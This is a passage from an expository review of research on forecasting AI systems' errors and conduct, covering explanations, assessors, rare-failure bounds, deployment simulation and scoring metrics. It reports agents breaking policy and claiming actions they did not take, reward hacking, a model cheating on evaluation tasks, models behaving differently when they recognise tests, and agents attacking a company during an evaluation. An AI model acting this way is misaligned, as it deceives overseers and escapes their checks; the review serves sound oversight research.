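In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. One question was whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the altered version asked about a sports car. When participants saw GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The gain in accuracy amounts to about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance, although Hong and Roth describe it as consistent. On questions altered to reverse an assumption, participants were right only 40% of the time even with the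 explanation, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The participants' notes suggest that explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the altered question. In other cases, participants relied on a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the new answer, and some abandoned a correct prediction because of it.

Mayne and colleagues got more encouraging results with 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For example, a model might judge whether a patient had heart disease, and a predictor would then forecast the model's judgment of a patient who differed in one or two respects. Across 7,000 such pairs, the models' explanations of their first judgments reduced the predictors' errors by 11% to 37%. These explanations helped slightly more than those from other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have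 some information about their own decisions that outsiders lack.

Even so, between 6% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong forecast. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it did swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women.

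Some prediction errors would remain even with perfect explanations, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. For this reason, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that researchers should not judge an explanation by a single run. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of this randomness for two open models. Always predicting the model's most likely answer would remove 78% of the errors for one model and 91% for the other. The explanations removed about 35% for both, so randomness accounts for less than half of the errors that remained.

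The predictors in that study were themselves language models, which may be poor substitutes for people. In Hong and Roth's experiments, explanations raised accuracy by an average of about 15 percentage points for a stronger language model and about 31 for a weaker one, but by 2 points for people. The language model they compared directly with people matched their predictions only about 60% of the time on questions with two possible answers.

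Explanations also help less on less structured tasks. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of mistakes and unusual behaviour on open-ended prompts, using five predictor models, the strongest of which was Claude Opus 4.8. Ordinary explanations from two Qwen models did not help the predictors. After the Qwen models were trained to explain themselves, they gave confident, specific explanations that helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. Explanations that are useful for tables of patient data may therefore not help someone supervising an open-ended assistant.

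### Users, operators, developers and auditors

People in different roles know different things about a system, so they can't all make the same forecasts.

| Role | What the person usually has to go on | What she needs to foresee |
|---|---|---|
| User | Her own request and a few past answers | Whether this answer will be right |
| Trained operator | Local conditions and past failures at her workplace | Which cases to hand over and when to step in |
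| Developer | Large sets of test results and access to the model | Where the system will fail across many uses |
| Auditor | Documents, logs and tests on a sample | Whether failures will stay within a limit |

Suppose a firm's system reads the amounts due from 1,000 invoices and gets 800 right. The developer has trained an assessor that uses each file's format to predict the system's chance of success. It gives 750 invoices a 96% chance and the other 250 a 32% chance, and both figures are accurate. The operator sees only an ordinary list of invoices and knows that the system is right 80% of the time.

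The developer's Brier score is 0.083 and the operator's is 0.16. The difference matters more if the firm tolerates an error rate of at most 5%. The developer can accept the 750 good invoices, which contain 30 errors, so the predictably valid region is 75%. The operator can't separate the good invoices from the bad ones, so hers is zero. An auditor who tests a large sample will correctly forecast about 200 errors in the next 1,000 invoices, but the operator still won't know which invoices to check.

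Zhou and colleagues hold that predictability depends on which predictors are allowed, as with the six cars, and on the data and computing power those predictors have. The invoice system is therefore predictable for the developer but not for the operator. On liability, they consider harm foreseeable if any available and conceivable diligent method could have predicted it. By that test, the firm could have foreseen the errors even though the operator could not.

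The operator may also know things the developer doesn't. If a supplier has just started billing in another currency, she may expect errors on its invoices before any appear in the assessor's records.

Training can help an operator, but the most useful kind may be training in the work itself. In the programming study, Dissanayake and colleagues found that beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are uncertain. Participants' success also rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they had seen the results of the first, though their confidence hardly changed. The improvement may reflect feedback, practice or both.

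### Whether machine forecasts can replace human foresight

If the developer can forecast a system's errors, she could pass her forecasts on to the operator. People disagree about whether that would make the system predictable enough for human oversight.

One side holds that the person responsible for a system must be able to foresee its results herself. Moyes of Article 36 starts from the human user for this reason. It seems unfair to blame an operator for failures she could not have anticipated, and if she merely follows a second machine, she has no independent grounds for overruling the first. Vafa and colleagues apply a similar standard to language models, saying that the best model is the one whose successes people can predict most reliably.

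The other side can reply that responsible people already depend on forecasts they couldn't make themselves. A ship's captain is responsible for her ship but gets the weather forecast from someone else. She needs the forecaster to have a good record, and she needs the authority to stay in port. A rule that required people to predict a system's performance unaided would also forbid the firm from using its system on the 750 good invoices, even though a sound assessor can identify them. Pacchiardi and colleagues see assessors as an extra layer of safety that takes few resources to add. They acknowledge that people may mistake a safer system for a safe one, but they expect good design and user education to limit this problem and the benefits to outweigh it.

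The captain's case depends on good forecasts and on people using them well. The easiest forecast to pass on is the system's own, and it is often poor. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models from three families to forecast their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. The models were not using extended reasoning, so newer reasoning models might do better.

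*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,364 participants answered questions and could revise their answers after getting help. One group saw a language model's answer, and another also saw the model's stated confidence in it.

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer only | 63.0% | 69.0% | 66.7% | 77.7% |
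| Answer and stated confidence | 62.4% | 69.9% | 68.5% | 84.5% |

The model's answers made people more accurate in both groups. Showing people the model's stated confidence as well made little difference to their accuracy but made them considerably more confident. People who saw the stated confidence were overconfident by about 15 percentage points, compared with 9 for those who saw only the answer. A supervisor in that position would check less of the work without being much better at judging it.

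People can shift towards a model's answer even when it comes without a stated confidence. In the first study in *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants chatted with a language model to answer a question. The probability they gave to the correct answer rose from 0.52 to 0.75, but the probability they gave to the model's guess rose more, from 0.53 to 0.81. Whether the model presented arguments made no significant difference to how much people improved.

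These results are evidence against showing people a model's stated confidence. The evidence against showing them a good assessor's forecasts is less clear, because neither experiment gave people calibrated forecasts from a separate program and measured which cases they accepted. The evidence on people's unaided judgment is no better, so it gives little support for requiring operators to work without machine forecasts.

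If the operator at the invoice firm accepts only the 750 invoices that the assessor recommends, 4% will contain errors. If she also accepts half of the other 250, because she is busy or the files look fine, the error rate rises to about 13%. The firm could prevent this by blocking those invoices automatically, but then the assessor would make the decision and the operator would have little left to oversee except the assessor. It would then be most useful for her to predict when the assessor is likely to be wrong, such as when the supplier changes currency. To test whether she can, the missing experiment would have to include cases in which the assessor fails and record whether she overrules it.

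## Forecasting conduct and rare failures

The operator at the invoice firm wanted to know which amounts the system would misread. If the firm also let the system pay the invoices, it could read every amount correctly and still pay a supplier whose invoice no manager had approved. An assessor trained on correct and incorrect readings wouldn't predict that. A forecast of success doesn't cover conduct, which is what a system does, including things nobody asked for.

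### Completed tasks and broken rules

τ-bench, the customer-service simulation, mostly judges an agent by whether the company's database ends up in the right state. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examined how agents reached that state. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each of its airline and retail tasks. GPT-5 then checked the record of every run for faults such as breaking company policy, misstating it to the customer, inventing prices, or claiming to have done something that the agent had not done.

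Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs contained at least one fault. GPT-5 solved 58% of the retail tasks in all four runs, but no model solved more than 24% of tasks in all four runs without a fault.

The exact shares are uncertain because GPT-5 was judging its own runs and some of the tasks are faulty. The faults also vary in seriousness, since an agent failed the check whether it left a customer's question unanswered or broke a refund rule. But even if the share is 27%, someone who perfectly predicted which runs would succeed would still not know which of those runs contained a fault.

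In some tasks, success and good conduct are incompatible. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) gives agents everyday office work in which some action is off limits, such as making a payment without approval or messaging a contact who has opted out. In two of its categories, an agent can fully meet the goal only by breaking the rule. The best it can do within the rules is complete part of the work, stop and report. A forecast that the agent will finish such a task is therefore also a forecast that it will break the rule, and a buyer who chose the agent with the highest completion rate on these tasks would be choosing the one that broke the rules most often.

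### Asking a model what it would do

The easiest way to forecast a model's conduct is to ask it. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 model configurations from six developers to estimate how often they would behave in particular ways on nine sets of tests. The tests covered conduct such as lying under pressure, exploiting flaws in a scoring system and breaking company policy. One set measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each academic subject when the user pushed back. The researchers then compared each model's estimates with its measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates rose and fell exactly in line with the measured rates, and 0 would mean no such relationship.

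| Basis for the forecast | Average correlation with the model's conduct |
|---|---|
| Model's estimate for itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Model's estimate for AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| Model's estimate for itself, after seeing the test questions | 0.24 |
| Model's estimate for AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' estimates for themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
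| Other models' measured conduct | 0.53 |

The gap between 0.24 and 0.28 could be due to chance, so we can't conclude that models know more about AI agents in general than about themselves. But asking a model about itself gave no advantage. Its answers about itself also matched other models' conduct almost as well as its own (0.25 against 0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models draw on a general picture of how AI assistants behave.

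Where a high rate would be harmful, models that had seen only a description gave estimates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. Llama-3.3-70B wrongly estimated that it would never give way to pushback in any subject. A model's assurance that it would not do something should therefore give an overseer little confidence.

Measuring other models works better, but not on every test. Other models' conduct predicted a model's exploitation of scoring flaws very well (0.89), but it did not predict results on one of the two tests of whether agents follow policy (−0.09), where models differ more from one another. A firm that wants to know whether its own agent will respect an approval rule may have to test that agent.

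The largest models in the study, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better at describing themselves than the smaller ones. That comparison covers only four text-based tests, because some of the large models behaved almost identically in every situation in the agent tests, which left nothing to predict. The researchers also used only low-effort reasoning settings. Training four models on records of their own conduct made them better at narrow predictions, but it also changed their conduct, so their new forecasts partly described how they had behaved before the training.

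This is compatible with Mayne and colleagues' more encouraging results on models' explanations. An explanation concerns a decision the model has just made, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates across many situations.

Models' answers predict their own choices much better when the questions are about the world. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social-science experiments. They used 16 separate prompts for each case. Three were for a probability, such as the patient's chance of having the disease. The other 13 were for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient if the chance of disease is at least a third, or whether to accept a bet at the equivalent odds of two to one.

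The researchers assumed that a single hidden number, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. They inferred it from the answers to some prompts and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on the concordance index, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two possible values. For the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were less consistent. For example, they often needed a higher probability to act when the prompt described the same decision as a bet.

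So a capable model can estimate how likely a patient is to be ill and act on that estimate, even if it can't estimate how often it would give in to a user. Its estimates about the world help an overseer when the right action follows from the facts. They help less with misconduct, because a system may detect that an invoice lacks approval and pay it anyway. None of the 13 decisions gave the model an incentive to break a rule, and each was a single choice with no tools and no later steps. Smolin and Wilder leave longer tasks to future work.

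Beliefs also vary between runs. In another experiment, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote out reasoning about a case and then estimated the probability several times. About half of the variation in the estimates for each case depended on which reasoning the model had written beforehand. An overseer can therefore rely less on a model's beliefs in one run to predict what it will do in the next.

### Learning from a reasoning trace

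A model's reasoning trace, the text it writes before answering, is often a poor account of how it reached the answer, so an overseer can't rely on reading it as an explanation. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) therefore trained programs to find patterns in traces without treating the traces as explanations. Each program starts as a copy of the model whose behaviour it will forecast. Given one question, trace and answer, it forecasts either how often the model would repeat the answer or how much the answer depends on each part of the question.

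To get training data, the researchers ran the model ten times on each question and ten more times with each part removed. If the model gives the same answer in all ten original runs but in only four runs without one sentence, that sentence scores (10 − 4)/10 = 0.6. The researchers compared their forecasters with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same traces without special training. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means the forecasts put every case in the right order and 0 means no relationship.

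| Model and outcome to forecast | Trained forecaster | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Think, repeating its answer | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think, effect of removing text | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, repeating its answer | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, effect of removing text | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.52 |

The trained forecasters did better in every comparison, with less than a ten-thousandth of the estimated computation, but their advantage was uneven. The trained forecaster that predicted whether OLMo would repeat its answer scored 0.63 on logic puzzles, against 0.25 for GPT-5.4 and 0.07 for Claude. Claude was slightly ahead of it on factual claims, and no forecaster scored above 0.14 on mathematical word problems.

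Levy and colleagues also say that both kinds of forecast get substantially worse without the reasoning. Their figures support this only for forecasts of repeated answers, where the correlation fell from 0.57 to 0.32. For forecasts of the effect of removing text, it fell from 0.72 to 0.71, so that forecaster did almost as well with only the question and the answer.

Forecasters trained on two of the three datasets did poorly on the third. For repeated answers, the correlations were 0.24, 0.12 and almost zero. Further training on the new dataset raised all three, but an overseer would have to repeat that training whenever the work changed. Both target models are also small, and they answered written questions without tools. A firm that rents a commercial model could not copy it to build a forecaster.

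Neither outcome is misconduct, although a model whose answer changes when someone removes an irrelevant sentence deserves suspicion. The study's closest task to forecasting conduct was predicting whether OLMo had relied on a hint from the user. The best of the trained forecasters scored 0.80, only slightly ahead of Claude's 0.77.

### What a clean test record proves

The worst kinds of misconduct should be rare, so forecasters have few examples to learn from. A developer may run thousands of tests without seeing any, but can still estimate an upper limit on the failure rate if the tests are independent and resemble real use.

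If the system fails at a rate p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−pn). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the bound is

p ≈ 3/n.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
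| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but trials without failures can't show that. One failure in 3,000 trials would raise the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

Repeated runs of the same task may not be independent. A developer who runs 30 tasks 100 times each has 3,000 runs but only 30 tasks. If some tasks provoke the misconduct and others never do, a clean result on all 30 shows only that fewer than about 10% of tasks provoke it. The bound also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.

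### Extrapolating from small tests

Counting failures wastes information, because a run with no failures may have come close to one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) recover some of this information by estimating, for each query, the probability that the model will respond with the unwanted behaviour. They can often calculate this from the model's token probabilities without waiting for the behaviour to appear. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries increases.

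For each query, the researchers turn the probability q into a score, −log(−log q). They plot each of the ten highest scores in the test against the logarithm of the number of queries in which one would expect a score that high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reason to expect roughly a straight line. They fit one and extend it to the number of queries they expect in real use.

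If the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance, the size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight-line trend continues, the exponent shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 2.7 and then to 1.8. The worst query in 100,000 would then produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts. A developer who had tried each of her 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly not have seen the behaviour.

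Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. Their forecasts of the highest probability among 90,000 queries, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, this fell to 72%, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give the developer false confidence.

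The researchers also used multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and similar conduct. They varied the model's standing instructions and forecast the highest probability that it would choose the misaligned answer. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 where no instructions in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely choice, which is where a developer most needs a forecast. The researchers acknowledge that a model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do in an open-ended task.

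The largest simulated deployment had at most a thousand times as many queries as the test. Its queries came from the same source as the test queries, so the results show how well the method handles more queries but not whether it works under different conditions.

### Forecasts checked after release

OpenAI has compared forecasts of its models' misconduct with what happened in real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counts the replies that show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the same grader counts such replies in real conversations.

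When the rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. For disallowed content such as sexual material, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused problems before.

Forecasting the rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model in only 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better. It did better where rates had changed a lot, and was more accurate in 8 of those 11 categories. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the model's training rewards. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

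They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, especially in how tools responded. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation. But the main results cover ordinary chat and leave out business customers, file attachments and OpenAI's coding agent. Agents rely heavily on tools, so their conduct is probably harder to forecast.

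The method can also find misbehaviour that nobody had listed, because an automated audit searches the simulated replies for new types before the researchers make their forecasts. They report that the audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. This partly answers the objection that people can only forecast outcomes they have already thought of, though the audit can only find conduct that occurs in the simulation and that it classifies as bad.

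### Why conduct may change after testing

Some actions are too risky to test for real. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank screens its customer-service agents in simulated conversations. Tools that would change a customer's records return made-up responses, which protects customers but leaves the real side effects untested. The invoice system could pass such a test and still pay a supplier twice because the real payment software was slow to confirm the first payment.

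People also use models in ways that test queries don't reflect. If each attempt to get a forbidden answer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A person who learns from each refusal may need far fewer attempts. Jones and colleagues simulated only attackers who don't adapt, and they point out that ordinary users may also use a more capable model in new ways. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which testers had not anticipated.

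The most awkward problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, report that this has already influenced the results of alignment tests. It undermines the 3/n bound, because trials that the model recognises may not show how it behaves at other times. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of them. A developer who has run 3,000 trials without a failure then has only 300 informative ones, so the bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. If the model recognises every test, the trials provide no bound. The developer can't easily find out how many tests the model recognised, since it may recognise a test without mentioning it.

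Williams and colleagues found that their models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often in replays of real conversations as in actual use, and far less often than in traditional tests. Designers who test how an agent handles a rare emergency have no stock of real conversations to replay, so they have to invent the scenario and risk revealing to the model that it is being tested.

### What an overseer can expect from a forecast

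A good conduct forecast can give an overseer an estimate of, or an upper bound on, how often a particular version of a system will engage in a named kind of conduct under conditions like those of the test. The invoice firm could use that to decide how many payments to audit, or whether to use the system at all. The acceptable rate depends on how much harm each violation would do.

The operator also needs a monitor to find the payments that break the rule. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 payments break it, and the monitor flags 90% of those and 1% of the proper payments. It would flag 90 violations and 999 proper payments, so about 8% of its warnings would be right. But the operator would have to check only 1,089 payments to catch 90 of the 100 violations.

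The firm needs violations to test whether the monitor catches 90% of them, and a well-behaved system produces very few. The firm can plant some, as Dissanayake and colleagues planted defects in code, but the system's own violations may look different. A monitor for missing approvals also may not detect it if the system starts emailing suppliers to ask for discounts.

For the most harmful conduct, the firm shouldn't rely on a forecast if it can restrict what the system can do. If the payment software rejects every invoice without a manager's code, the operator no longer has to predict whether the system will follow the approval rule. She only has to consider whether it could obtain a code or bypass the software.

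## Why published results are hard to compare

The invoice firm could save itself some testing if published results showed which forecasting method works best, but those results are hard to compare. When GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed its own programming work, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.58, while assessors that used demand ratings averaged 0.84 on familiar kinds of question. These figures come from different models doing different work, so the gap is weak evidence that the firm should train an assessor and ignore the system's own confidence. Even when the models and tasks are the same, the ranking of methods can depend on which score the researchers chose.

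### What the formal definition leaves open

Zhou and colleagues offer a general definition. A system's unpredictability is the lowest expected forecasting loss that any predictor within a stated budget can reach. In the simplest case, this is

Q = min E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

where the minimum runs over every predictor p̂ in a family F_b. The letters i, s and u stand for a task, a system and a user. V is the outcome to forecast, and v is the value it turns out to have. The score S penalises the forecast according to what happened, and E averages the penalty over the tasks, systems and users of interest. The budget b can limit the predictor's computing power, memory, time, data or number of parameters.

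In an example from Zhou and colleagues, Q measures how hard it is to forecast whether GPT-4 will respond well to requests from a user called Alice. If another user asks harder or more varied questions, the same model will have a different Q for that user.

Without a budget, the definition would make every deterministic system perfectly predictable, because some computable function gives the right forecast for every task, even if nobody could find it in practice. A budget excludes most of these functions, so Q depends on how large a budget the researcher sets.

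No one can try every predictor in a large family, so researchers rarely observe the minimum. Apart from sampling error, a published score is only an upper limit on Q. If an assessor forecasts well, the system is at least that predictable, but bad forecasts can come from either an erratic system or a poor assessor. The weak results for most of PredictaBoard's 492 pairs of language models and assessors therefore don't show that the models are unpredictable.

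Anyone who applies the formula also has to make several choices:

- The outcome can be a correct answer, a safe one, the energy used, or the working hours that a software firm saves in six months.
- The predictor can be a person, the system itself or a separate program.
- The predictor may know only the length of a question, or it may also know that a stronger system got the question wrong.
- The forecast can come before the system runs or after it has produced an output. Zhou and colleagues note that forecasting is easier with the output in hand, especially for safety.
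- The forecast can cover one request or the average over a whole benchmark.
- The horizon can be close to zero, as when a data team decides whether to send one record to a language model. It can also be very long, as when scientists forecast how dependent on a chatbot a user will become.
- The score can be any proper scoring rule, meaning one under which no forecast does better on average than the true probability.

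Two proper scoring rules can rank systems' predictability differently, even when the forecaster knows the true chance of success on every task. Suppose an even system has a 90% chance of success on every task, while a split system always succeeds on 60% of its tasks and has a 50% chance on the rest. A forecaster who knows these chances gets a Brier score of 0.09 for the even system and 0.10 for the split one, but a log loss of 0.33 for the even system and 0.28 for the split one. The even system is therefore more predictable by the Brier score and less predictable by log loss.

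Under any of these rules, a system that always fails is perfectly predictable, because a predictor that always forecasts failure has a loss of zero. Q is therefore zero for any family that includes that predictor. To address this, Zhou and colleagues define a "validity envelope", the largest part of the work on which expected success is at least ω and the forecasting loss is at most σ. A system that always fails has an empty envelope for any ω above zero, but someone has to choose ω and σ.

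Simple behaviour doesn't guarantee that a system's errors are easy to predict. A program that labels every photograph "cat" has perfectly predictable output, but a predictor has to recognise cats to forecast which labels will be wrong.

### Two systems on 100 tasks

Suppose two systems attempt the same 100 tasks and state their confidence in each. System A always states 0.9 and succeeds on 90. System B states 0.8 on 60 tasks and gets all of them right. It states 0.4 on the other 40 and gets 10 right, for a total of 70.

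| Measure | System A | System B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 70% | A |
| Calibration error (ECE) | 0 | 0.18 | A |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.108 | A |
| AUROC, counting ties as half | 0.5 | 0.93 | B |
| Reduction in Brier score compared with always forecasting the system's own success rate | 0 | 49% | B |
| Predictably valid region at 5% error tolerance | 0 | 60% | B |
| Predictably valid region at 10% error tolerance | 100% | 60% | A |

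B is underconfident by 0.2 on 60% of the tasks and overconfident by 0.15 on the other 40%, which gives a calibration error of 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.18. Its Brier score is

(60 × 0.2² + 10 × 0.6² + 30 × 0.4²) / 100 = 0.108.

B's 70 successes and 30 failures make 2,100 pairs of one success and one failure. The success has the higher confidence in 1,800 pairs and the same confidence in 300. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 1,950/2,100, or about 0.93. Always forecasting a 70% chance of success for B would have scored 0.21, and B's score of 0.108 is 49% lower. A's confidence is the same as its success rate, so its score is no better than that simple forecast's.

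The regions differ because A's stated confidence is the same for every task, so the user can accept either all of its work, with 10% errors, or none of it. She can accept B's work on the 60 tasks with a stated confidence of 0.8 and get no errors, but accepting the rest as well would raise the error rate to 30%.

Small details can reverse several of these results. A's region at 10% is 100% only if the rule allows an error rate of exactly 10%. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe the errors as "below" the tolerance. Read strictly, that word would cut A's region to zero, as would one more failure. With the AUROC formula printed in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which ignores ties, A would score 0, as though its confidence were exactly backwards. If B's developer relabelled 0.8 as 1 and 0.4 as 0.25, B's calibration error would fall to zero and its Brier score to 0.075, which is better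 than A's. B's work would be no different. (The developer would really have to choose the labels from earlier tasks.)

A buyer who only wants to keep costs down needs to know what an error costs, which isn't in the table. Suppose a person can do any of the tasks correctly for $5. With A, the buyer accepts everything and pays for 10 errors. With B, the buyer accepts 60 tasks and spends $200 on having a person do the other 40. A is cheaper than B only if an error costs less than $20. If an error costs more than $50, having a person do all 100 tasks is cheaper than accepting all of A's work.

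### Rankings that change with the score

Reversals like these occur in real systems. When Pacchiardi and colleagues ranked pairs of language models and assessors by the size of the predictably valid region, the ranking at a 20% tolerance differed from those at 10% and 5%. Of two pairs they plot, one has the larger region at 20% and the other at 10%, so a developer could truthfully advertise either as the more predictable by choosing the right tolerance. The top pairs also changed when the questions came from BIG-Bench Hard instead of MMLU-Pro.

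Pacchiardi and colleagues also report a summary that doesn't require a tolerance, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. It averages the success rate among accepted tasks over every possible rejection rate. In the example above, A would score 0.90 and B about 0.93, but a user who can tolerate 10% errors would rather have A. The average gives weight to rejection rates that a particular user may never consider.

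Pacchiardi and colleagues also point out that Brier scores depend on accuracy, so they recommend AUROC or Winkler's score for comparing models with different success rates. A 2022 study that Zhou and colleagues describe shows how much the choice of metric matters. The researchers had four sizes of GPT-3 tidy up data, such as dates in inconsistent formats. They forecast which results would be correct, using both an assessor and each model's own confidence. The table gives the forecasts' Brier scores. The figures in brackets, calculated from the reported accuracies, show how much lower each score is than if the forecast had always been the model's average success rate.

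| GPT-3 model | Accuracy | Assessor | Model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 52.4% | 0.144 (42%) | 0.122 (51%) |
| 1.3 billion | 58.0% | 0.141 (42%) | 0.116 (52%) |
| 6.7 billion | 62.5% | 0.130 (45%) | 0.108 (54%) |
| 175 billion | 68.9% | 0.125 (42%) | 0.096 (55%) |

The assessor's Brier score is better for the largest model than for the smallest because the largest model is more accurate. The assessor's advantage over the simple forecast is 42% for both, so it is no better at picking out the larger model's errors. The models' own confidence does seem to improve a little with size.

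Even the 42% reduction may overstate how well the assessor distinguishes between tasks. Accuracy varied a lot with the number of worked examples in the prompt (the standard deviation was about 0.23 for the smallest model). An assessor that knew only the number of examples could have achieved perhaps half of that reduction.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* bases its overall predictability score on the Brier score, so accuracy also affects that score, although the paper describes its metrics as independent of raw accuracy.

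The choice of tasks can also change a ranking. Pan and colleagues warn that the ranking of agents depends on the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty, the judge and how researchers hold back tasks for the final test. They point to a statistical method that estimates how much of an apparent difference between agents comes from some agents suiting particular tasks. If system A does better than B only on spreadsheet tasks, a benchmark with twice as many of them will favour A and can change the ranking, even if neither system has changed.

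### Faulty tasks

All of these scores compare forecasts with recorded outcomes, so errors in the records affect them too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* removed the 24 faulty airline tasks from τ-bench, and measured predictability improved for almost every agent, with calibration improving most. The paper explains that an agent can solve a task, state high confidence and still look overconfident because the answer key is wrong.

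Errors in a benchmark's answer key can greatly distort measured calibration. Suppose an agent solves 45 of 50 tasks and always states 90% confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated. If the answer key wrongly rejects 10 of its solutions, its measured success rate falls to 70% and its calibration error rises from 0 to 0.20. A developer who responded by training the agent to be less confident would make its real calibration worse.

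Repeatability didn't reliably improve when the researchers removed the faulty tasks. That makes sense because a faulty answer key can reject the same correct solution on every run, making the agent appear to fail consistently. A bad benchmark can therefore distort one kind of predictability while hardly affecting another.

The comparison doesn't prove that the faulty keys caused all of the apparent overconfidence. Measured accuracy also rose on the remaining 26 tasks, and some of those tasks may have been easier. An overconfident agent looks better calibrated on easy tasks. To separate the two effects, someone would have to correct the 24 faulty tasks and rescore the same runs, which is impossible where the original instructions were ambiguous. A calibration figure from all 50 tasks is therefore not comparable with one from the 26.

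### What counts as a failure

Even with a perfect answer key, people have to agree on what counts as a failure. Pan and colleagues list the lack of an agreed definition first among the challenges in their field. Unlike most benchmarks, they would count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is unsupported and refers the question to a person, and as a failure when it reaches a correct answer by invalid reasoning.

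Suppose a system receives 100 requests, answers 70 correctly, gets 10 wrong and refers 20 to a person. Its success rate is 70% if referrals count as failures, 88% if researchers exclude them, and 90% if they count as successes. If 5 of the correct answers rest on invented premises, the rate under Pan and colleagues' rule is 85%. Assessors trained on these different labels would be forecasting different outcomes, even though the system did the same work.

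METR had to make a similar decision in June 2026, when it measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and the model sometimes tried to cheat on its tasks. METR's estimate of the 50% horizon ranged from 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures to over 270 hours if they counted as successes.

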